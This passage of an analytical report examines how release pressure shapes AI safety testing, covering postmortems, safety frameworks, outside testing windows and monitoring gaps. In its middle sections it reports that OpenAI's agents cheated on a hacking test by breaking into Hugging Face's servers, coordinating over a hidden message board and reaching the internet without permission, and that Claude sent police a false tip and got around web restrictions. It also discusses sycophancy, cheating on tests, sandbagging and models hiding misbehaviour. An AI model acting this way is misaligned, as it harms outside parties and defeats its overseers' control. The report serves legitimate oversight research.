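None of the four companies says in its explanation that staff ran out of time. OpenAI, Google and xAI mention neither a deadline nor a competitor. Anthropic writes about the weeks it spent preparing for the Opus 4.7 launch, but presents them as sufficient. With its soak periods, the company comes closest to admitting that some changes reached everyone too soon.

Outsiders have supplied the missing context. In *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, Albergotti (2024) published Pichai's memo and argued that the Gemini failure showed how far the AI race had forced Google to speed up. That is plausible, but Albergotti cites no test that Google skipped to meet a deadline. Pichai's April note announced both the new launch requirements and a reorganisation meant to "improve velocity and execution". At xAI, Musk had promised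 a significantly better Grok on 4 July, and Grok 4 was due within days of the incident. As with Google, this suggests that schedule pressure played a part but does not prove it.

A better test of the claim is to ask what extra time would have changed. One tester would have found Gemini's fault in a few minutes, and Grok's showed up overnight. Testers can measure sycophancy with a fixed set of messages. The search model in the section on theory predicts that a shorter test window will first miss the hazards that take longest to find, but most of these faults were quick to find for anyone who thought to look. Nobody had put them on the list of things to check. Hurry could still be the reason, much as Mozilla's testers narrowed their range of tests to keep up with faster releases.

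A delay might well have helped with GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy tests had already begun, so OpenAI could have held the update until the tests were ready. But someone would have had to take the testers' unease seriously, and the good scores gave the company a reason not to.

The effects of product goals are easier to trace. OpenAI rewarded its model for answers that users liked, then picked a version called HH partly because it brought people back. Google aimed for variety, and Anthropic for shorter waits and shorter answers. xAI had earlier instructed Grok to be engaging. Each aim contributed to the fault that followed, and in OpenAI's case the measure of success improved as the fault got worse. A longer A/B test with the same measure could have made HH look even better.

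Lambert doubts that pressure to retain users had much to do with the incident, because leading people who train model behaviour at several AI companies have told him they don't think about retention at all. That is compatible with the newspaper's account, since a company can use a retention figure to choose between versions of a model even if the people who train it don't think about retention. The company remained interested in the figure after the incident. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

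One postmortem, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), does include the order of releases in its explanation of a comic fault, the models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, but staff did not find this especially alarming. After GPT-5.4 came out in March, they traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of answers but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin", and the habit had spread from there to ordinary conversations. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it developed the same habit. Staff noticed this as soon as they tested the model in the company's coding tool, so they added an instruction to suppress the habit.

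When companies train the next model before they understand the last one, a fault can pass from one to the other, much as trouble with one product spreads to the next in Repenning's model of fire fighting. In this case the harm was limited to a few stray mentions of goblins. A tendency toward flattery or deception could presumably spread the same way, and staff would find it harder to spot than an unusual word.

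### Which failures get a postmortem

Companies write postmortems about failures that the public has already noticed. All four of the main cases became obvious within days or weeks, through screenshots or complaints from paying customers. Harms that build over months, or that their victims don't notice, seldom attract attention this way. The sample therefore leaves out the hazards that tight schedules would in theory hide, so it is weak evidence of how often deadlines conceal them.

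The sample also lacks launches that went well. Finding that three of the four launches had been rushed would not be evidence that rushing made a difference if three-quarters of all launches at these companies were rushed. Nobody outside the companies knows what proportion of launches were rushed overall.

Companies also choose which causes to name in a postmortem. A missing test or a stray piece of code is comfortable to name, since engineers can fix it within weeks. Launch dates are set by senior managers, who usually approve what the company publishes, and an admission that they ignored warnings to meet a date could be used in court. The absence of deadlines from a postmortem is therefore weak evidence that there were none. OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting that its leaders had overruled a warning, which is more embarrassing than a gap in the tests.

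Critics and former staff have biases too. People who had doubts before a failed launch have good reason to talk to a reporter, while those who had doubts before a successful one may have forgotten them. Some of the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries had the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Their account and OpenAI's agree on the main facts of the GPT-4o launch, and neither identifies a target date.

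## Incidents during testing and internal use, where no launch was due

Launch reviews apply only to models about to be released to customers. AI companies also run models that no customer will ever use, and they train and test future products long before anyone sets a launch date. Staff use models for their own work too, which is called *internal deployment* whether or not the public ever gets the model. At these stages, staff have to notice hazards without a launch review. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their models had misbehaved on other organisations' real systems during tests. Both companies published enough dates to show how long they took to notice.

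### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The models were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from a research model that it never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use, played a smaller part.

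The models worked as *agents*, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. For about two months before the breach, agents had been leaving each other notes in an internal service that stored software packages. OpenAI calls this the message board. Some agents had also reached the internet when they were not supposed to. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates when people noticed something.

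| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board; forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June | On-call staff, after a security alert | ExploitGym agents using the message board and moving through the network | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders, after the package service failed | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of the service | Took it offline and rebuilt it; tests restarted on 7 July |
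| 17 July | OpenAI staff, after Hugging Face announced a breach | An attack on a company whose services OpenAI used | Asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Security staff, after another alert | Unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run | Began stopping the tests and investigating |
| 20 July | Staff at both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | Connected the two incidents; OpenAI went public the next day |

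The on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the people in charge of the outage response did not. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible". Two groups of employees had seen the behaviour, about a month apart, but what they knew had not reached those leaders.

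Those leaders thought the problem was a security hole in some software. The response team closed the hole and removed the exposed credentials, and the tests restarted. By the early hours of 8 July, agents were on the internet again. Restarting was reasonable for anyone who believed the fault lay in the package service, but someone who knew that agents had been finding ways online since May would have had more reason to expect another attempt.

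The warning in May may have been the most valuable, because OpenAI was still training its research models. It had trained the model behind most of the breach while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to that model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run. Acting on the warning in May might therefore have changed the model as well as stopped a test.

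OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. They may have thought the alert was normal for a hacking test, because it concerned a port sweep (a search for ways to connect to other computers) and they had traced it to models whose task was to attack software. Even someone who takes security seriously could easily dismiss such an alert.

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. Nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

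The evidence on the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both focus on those warnings, but they take the dates from OpenAI's report. Three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days investigating the incident, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. They studied how and why the agents cooperated rather than what employees told one another. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the evidence, since nothing required the company to release so much detail, as Platformer points out.

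### What OpenAI had been monitoring

OpenAI already had a system, *chain-of-thought monitoring*, that might have caught the agents earlier. An automated monitor reads the reasoning a model writes as it works, along with its actions, and flags signs of misbehaviour. In August 2026, OpenAI said that before the incident this monitoring had covered many of its most advanced training runs and "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents. It had not covered the tests that led to the breach. According to the technical report, the work had focused particularly on internal coding "rather than research workloads".

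The company had also not extended its product safeguards to all internal tests. It had a good reason to leave out filters that block hacking, since ExploitGym is supposed to measure the most a model can do and such a filter would lower the score. But this does not explain the missing monitoring, because a monitor that only reads transcripts and alerts staff does not change the score.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. A safety test of the finished product would therefore have been a poor guide to what the same model might do in the laboratory without those safeguards.

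OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, since the company has used the incident to improve its monitors. Staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach but let the test continue. More alerts would have helped only if someone had been more willing to stop the test. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can quickly rule out a real problem.

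### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's case was far less serious, but the company took much longer to notice it. On 18 July, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description of a suspect.

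Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive when using a real website, but had not thought to rule out filling in forms. The tip went to spam, and no investigator received it.

Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nearly all of it was in detection. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it on 7 October, nine days later.

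Anthropic published the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others from its tests and internal use. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

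Anthropic had described the likely reason for the slow detection before it found the tip. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explains that the company had built up monitoring of its internal coding agents, but adds, "What this work missed was evaluations". Staff watched some high-risk tests in real time. For most of the others, automated reviews covered only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

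Sampling works well for measuring common faults but poorly for finding rare ones. A company that reviews one transcript in 100 has a 1 percent chance of finding an action that occurred once, and about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one example of an action that occurred in 50 transcripts. It would probably miss a single false tip, even if its reviewers could recognise one every time.

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to begin searching its old records more thoroughly in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed some transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search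 to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The fourth incident is useful evidence because a launch was close. It took place in January 2026, at most about five weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February. During a test, an early version of that flagship model got into somebody else's computer system, and Anthropic did not identify the incident for at least six months. An outside partner had built the test and mistakenly left it connected to the internet, which may have made the problem harder for Anthropic to spot.

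### Does attention follow the product?

These cases could mean that companies monitor what they plan to sell and neglect the rest. Coding agents are among both companies' main products, and both companies monitored their own staff's use of them but left a gap in evaluations. Public reporting has a similar bias. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, and presented its October report as part of an effort to publish more often at other times. The Next Web notes that European duties to report serious incidents apply only once a model is on the market. Ocasio's attention-based view would predict the same pattern inside a company, because a launch puts a model on a meeting's agenda, while there may be no such meeting for a research model.

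But a security team with no interest in products might have set the same priorities. A coding agent used by staff can change the company's software and may have access to secrets, whereas a test was supposed to run in a sealed environment, where mistakes would do little harm. Anthropic says it had been largely relying on the configuration of that environment as its only layer of defence. That sounds more like the company trusted the isolation too much than like it lacked interest in unreleased models. OpenAI also monitored many training runs, which aren't products either.

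A launch plan can focus attention on the result of a test while the model's conduct during the test goes unexamined. A company preparing a launch needs to know how capable the model is at hacking, and it can learn that from a test score without anyone reading what the model did along the way. OpenAI likewise runs ExploitGym to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need for release. This narrower version of the product explanation fits the January incident better than the simple version, in which attention follows the product. If the simple version were right, someone should have been studying the transcripts of Opus 4.6 in the weeks before its launch.

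The other main explanation is that people failed to pass on warnings, as they do in many organisations, and that release plans played no part. Security analysts took roughly this view in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). OpenAI admits weaknesses in how it handled and escalated early signs. It says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. It has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were somewhat unclear.

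This explanation fits the events at OpenAI in May and June well, because employees saw the behaviour but the leaders of the July response did not know what those employees had seen. It fits the false police tip badly, because for 72 days nobody at Anthropic had a warning to pass on. The product explanation could account for the missing monitors at both companies, but it does little to explain why an OpenAI team that had already noticed forbidden internet access did not get the message to the right people.

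The two explanations could also be connected. Companies that launch often get a lot of practice handling product faults, and their customers complain, as ChatGPT's users did after the GPT-4o update, whereas a model under test has no customers. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim raised the alarm, but the Philadelphia police did not know they had received anything. Hazards in internal work may therefore last longer even if a company cares about them as much as it does about product faults.

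Neither company blames a launch date. At OpenAI, the June alert came one day after the limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol began, and the tests restarted two days before that model reached ChatGPT. This timing is a reason to ask whether the schedule mattered, but it is very weak evidence that it did. OpenAI releases a main model roughly every two months, so about a quarter of all days fall within a week of a launch.

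Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model trains, faster than its systems could vet them. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, it flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the incidents it reported in July. It does not tie the pace to any release, but its account shows that checks on internal work can fall behind even without a launch date.

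### Records that could settle the question

The companies probably have the evidence to choose between these explanations. OpenAI could publish what the team did after it saw the forbidden internet access in May. If the team reported it and a manager replied that the model was not for release, that would strongly support the product explanation. If the team did not know whom to tell, or assumed the security staff already knew, ordinary miscommunication would be more likely.

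The records of 27 June and 7 July might show who was waiting for the ExploitGym results and when they needed them, which could reveal whether the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol had any influence. The schedule played a part if staff kept the tests going to have the results in time for the ChatGPT rollout on 9 July, but probably not if the results were for a research project with no deadline.

A larger comparison would be more informative than either incident. A company could take security alerts of similar severity from its products and its research, and count how many reached someone with the authority to stop the activity. If 30 of 40 product alerts did, but only 15 of 40 research alerts, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance and would lend a lot of support to the product explanation. Similar numbers would suggest that the company handled warnings equally well or badly in both areas.

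Alert records cannot show why some tests had no monitor. To find out, investigators would need the plans in which OpenAI and Anthropic decided what to monitor first. Those plans might rank activities by their importance to products, by the damage an agent could do, or by the cost of reading the transcripts. If a plan put evaluations last because everyone believed the test environments were sealed, that would be evidence against the product explanation, even at a company with a launch every few weeks.

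## What system cards, safety frameworks and published research cover

AI companies keep their test plans private, so outsiders have to infer them from the system cards and other release reports, safety frameworks and research papers that the companies publish. Several groups have counted what these documents cover across hundreds of models and papers. The main difficulty is that a hazard may be missing from a document either because nobody tested for it or because the company tested for it and didn't publish the result.

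### Social harms in release reports

For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored the reports from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social harm or cost. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 means a vague mention, 2 means a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 means enough detail to understand the test. The table shows yearly averages for the release reports, calculated from the study's quarterly figures.

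| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025, to September (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
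| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

By 2025, no subject's average score reached the level of a vague mention. Reporting on environmental impact fell furthest, although developers had shown in 2022 that they could do it. The fall in bias reporting is less certain, because its average score jumped from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, the highest since early 2023. Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same developer and found, for instance, that Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release.

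Outside evaluations scored 2.64, far higher than the 0.77 for developers' own. Part of this gap probably arises because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so a study of bias was likely to score well on bias. They scored each release report, however, on all seven subjects.

The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One interviewee from a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another said that companies did not report environmental costs because they did not want to look bad. Sensitive content got the most attention, which interviewees attributed to companies' fear for their reputations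 and to such content being easier to measure.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that some gaps exist because nobody has a reliable test, as with privacy and working conditions, and others because companies chose to give the subject low priority, as with environmental impact. Those choices may be more about what to publish than what to test, since a company knows roughly how much electricity it buys even if it doesn't publish the figure.

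Developers may also have moved effort to other hazards. The study left out joint evaluations with outside testers on subjects such as biological weapons, so a company that moved five researchers from bias to biosecurity would appear to have become less careful.

Frequent releases could also explain some of the decline. The data include more than four times as many models from 2024 as from 2022, and a team documenting more models will probably write less about each. But many developers contributed to the increase, and the study did not test for an effect of release schedules. Its data are public, so someone could add release dates and check whether a developer's reports become less detailed when its launches are closer together. The interviewees quoted in the paper mention time mainly as an obstacle to designing new tests, which one called "incredibly time consuming". That is a reason to expect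 developers to leave out hazards that have no test when the next launch is weeks away.

### Research papers and the product

Research papers can cover hazards that take too long to study before a launch. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these papers, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. The companies' safety work increasingly concentrated on testing and alignment (training a model to behave as intended), most of which researchers can do before anyone uses the product. The companies published less on bias, which they left largely to the universities.

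Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with what Strauss and colleagues considered high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucinations and copyright. The percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety, so they do not measure how much of the safety research covered these subjects.

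The companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, and 8 on misinformation, while the universities published 28 on accuracy and 53 on misinformation. These counts are adjusted for shared authorship. Because the universities published more than twice as many papers overall, accuracy's share of the companies' output was about twice its share of the universities', and misinformation's share was about a third as large. Customers notice when a product gives false answers, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who are not paying for the product. The counts are small, but they are some of the better quantitative evidence that product goals influence which hazards companies study.

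Commercial incentives alone can't explain why so little research covers harmful influence on users, because universities also published little on it. A search for words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion" found six company papers and 16 university papers, about 0.4 percent of the output of each. None of them covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. The universities may have lacked the data, since only the companies can see how millions of people use a chatbot over months.

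Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, which leads researchers to treat the model itself as the main source of danger. Secrecy may be another reason. A company that studies how its chatbot affects vulnerable users could create evidence for a lawsuit against it, and Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep findings internal. The study also excluded system cards. It searched only titles and abstracts for listed words, so it would have missed a paper about "emotional reliance" whose title and abstract used none of them.

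### How a safety framework fixes the list

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) named three *tracked categories*, the risks that OpenAI must test for before a major launch: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a risk had to meet five criteria:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a way for the model's abilities to lead to severe harm.
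- *Measurable*: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them.
- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new*: people could not do the same thing with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Naming a hazard that is slow to find can protect the time needed to look for it, in line with the search model. OpenAI's list does this for biological weapons, which are slow and expensive to test for properly. But the list's fifth criterion tends to exclude hazards that do their harm slowly. Emotional dependence would probably fail it, however many users were affected, because it builds over weeks and a company can do something about it.

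Under the second criterion, a hazard that nobody can measure cannot become a tracked category, so no launch has to wait for a test of it. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by adding *research categories*, for which it promised to develop better tests. One is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

The same revision removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI assessed before release. The company had previously checked whether its models could manipulate people, for example to swing an election. It now said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would rely on rules for users and monitoring for misuse, and keep studying the subject. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports mixed reactions. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that persuasion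 could be extremely dangerous to individuals such as children. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment.

The difficulty of measuring a risk is a fair practical concern, but it doesn't show how much harm a model could do. Nine days after the revision, OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update that flattered users. A persuasion test would probably not have caught this, because changing people's minds is different from agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI has since covered manipulation again, in the 2026 document it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. This is consistent with the interviewee's remark about regulation.

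### Automated tests for frequent launches

OpenAI gave its release cadence as one of four reasons for revising the framework. It could now improve and launch models more often, so it wanted "scalable" evaluations suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". These are automated tests that OpenAI must run on every model the framework covers. The framework calls slower checks, such as laboratory studies or expert red teaming, "deep dives". The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, can request one if the automated results leave it unsure.

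This is unusually direct evidence that the release schedule affects how a company looks for hazards. It does not show that the tests got worse, and in the search model faster tests freed time for slow hazards. But an automated test may miss an ability that a human expert would have found, and a reassuring score gives the group less reason to ask the expert. OpenAI planned periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, which should reduce this risk, but the framework does not specify how often to do them.

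Small updates could avoid these tests. The framework covered every frontier model that OpenAI planned to release, but it covered incremental updates only if they brought "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Someone would have to notice such an increase before the tests were required. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, though he welcomed the revised framework overall.

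A separate clause allowed OpenAI to lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, conclude that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the rival's. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The clause affects what OpenAI does about a hazard it has already found. It does not allow the company to skip the test, though a rival's launch might make a bad result less likely to delay a release.

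*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was how often the company promised to repeat its tests. Seven of the 12 scored 10 percent or less. Anthropic got full marks for setting the frequency by both elapsed time and changes in computing power. The Korean company Naver got 90 percent for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold.

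If a company tests only at launch, its release schedule determines when it looks for risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released their main models about every two months or less, so a rule requiring tests every three months would rarely make them test a new model earlier. The rule would matter more for models already on sale, which can become more dangerous as people find better ways to use them. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

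Nine companies scored zero on finding hazards that nobody has listed, and the other three scored 10 percent at most. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI, in an earlier version of its framework, had promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive". Companies may still do such work without promising it. But if searching for new hazards is optional and testing for listed ones is compulsory, a team short of time will presumably put the compulsory tests first.

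### Days given to outside testers

System cards rarely mention a lack of time. One exception is the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic wrote that it had used the model extensively to repair the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and "fix issues under time pressure". It was concerned that a model with harmful goals could tamper with its own tests. Anthropic did not think Opus 4.6 had done so, but warned that while "development timelines remain compressed", staff might accept code changes they did not fully understand. The company thus acknowledged that its schedule could make test results less reliable, though it did not say that it had dropped any test for lack of time.

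Some cards also give the dates on which outside organisations tested a model. The table draws on system cards and testers' reports quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that the blogger miclchen compiled with Claude and spot-checked. METR and Apollo Research are non-profit evaluators, SecureBio works on biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies.

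| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
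| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI; US CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI; US CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. GPT-5 came closest to this. METR received its first version of the model exactly 20 working days before the launch, but the evaluation took three weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also found that outsiders rarely had access more than a few weeks before a launch.

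These figures do not show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week for GPT-4.5 to three for GPT-5, then fell to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The shorter period was easier to justify because METR considered that model a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6. Many cards give no dates, and a company that allowed only two days may be less likely to report it.

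The windows also measure only how early a company shares a model. Its own staff may have been testing for months. Anthropic, for example, evaluated several versions of Opus 4.6 during training. Outside testers may get only a few days because the model was not ready sooner, because the company worried about leaks, or because supervising them takes up staff time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list security and staff time among the obstacles and acknowledge that longer evaluations could interfere with release schedules. They argue that with more time, testers could design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again.

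A short testing window can make a model look less capable than it is. In a test for dangerous abilities, that is more harmful than overestimating the model. METR said it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and only with simple supporting software, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

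Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. It received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, ten days before the launch. According to the system card, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments. This is the clearest case in the published cards of a developer launching a model before a slow test could be completed, as the search model predicts. Anthropic ran its own tests for misaligned behaviour, but it launched without Apollo's independent assessment.

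METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. It considered the discovery partly reassuring, because OpenAI had also caught and shared other misbehaviour. METR was more worried that a future model would seem to misbehave less because it had learned to hide its misbehaviour. It said that traditional testing before deployment could not rule this out, because doing so would take deep access to a company's internal systems. More days of testing would therefore not have been enough to address this concern.

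Independent testers do not evaluate every major model, either. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluation reports on only three of the 19 main models in the release table above: GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR also assessed developers' risks twice in 2026 on its own schedule.

### Scores that recur, and hazards without one

Developers often reuse tests from one system card in the next. The main results table for Opus 4.6 has 11 scores for coding, computer use, reasoning, science and similar skills. It also gives GPT-5.2's results for ten of them and Gemini 3 Pro's for nine. Customers and the managers planning the next model can quickly see from the table which model is best at repairing software, but not which is least likely to encourage a delusion.

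Repeating tests lets readers compare models, makes a sudden drop in scores hard to hide, and saves time, because a team can rerun a working test even when time is short. But a product team that knows which scores will appear beside its rivals' has a strong reason to plan for them, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict. Outsiders can't easily tell how far benchmarks influence roadmaps.

Safety tests recur too, mostly in the categories named in the frameworks. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has sections on AI research and cybersecurity, with familiar benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and Cybench, which tests hacking. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 again covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment and hacking. It also includes some new hacking benchmarks, so individual tests change within the same categories.

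Capability tests have to change as models become too capable for them to measure. Opus 4.6 scored about 100 percent on Cybench, and Anthropic said that its existing hacking tests could no longer track progress. On AI research, the model's scores had roughly reached the point where Anthropic could no longer easily rule out a dangerous level of ability. The company relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. These employees knew the model well, but they worked for the company that was about to launch it.

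Cheating can also make a recurring score unreliable. METR regularly estimates models' *time horizons*. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes tasks that take a skilled person an hour about half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it had to judge the model's abilities partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and from the general trend.

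Developers score other hazards late or not at all. Only 8 percent of the release reports that Reuel and colleagues examined mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. OpenAI published a sycophancy score only after the GPT-4o update, and made emotional reliance a standard test even later. Part of the reason, according to Strauss and colleagues, is that benchmarks draw on known failures, because someone has to decide in advance what counts as a wrong answer. That is much easier to do for faulty code than for a chatbot's conversation with a lonely user who has already talked to it many times.

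### Late and missing cards

In spring 2025, two large developers released prominent models without a card. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, describing the release as experimental, and published the card about three weeks later. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, according to Stelling and colleagues.

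OpenAI's and Google's reasons both depend on how the company classified the product. OpenAI may have been right that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and a full set of tests for severe risks may have been unnecessary if stronger models had already passed them. But a model that is not at the frontier can still mislead or hurt people. Calling a model "experimental" is a weaker reason when the public can already use it, because users face the same faults under any label.

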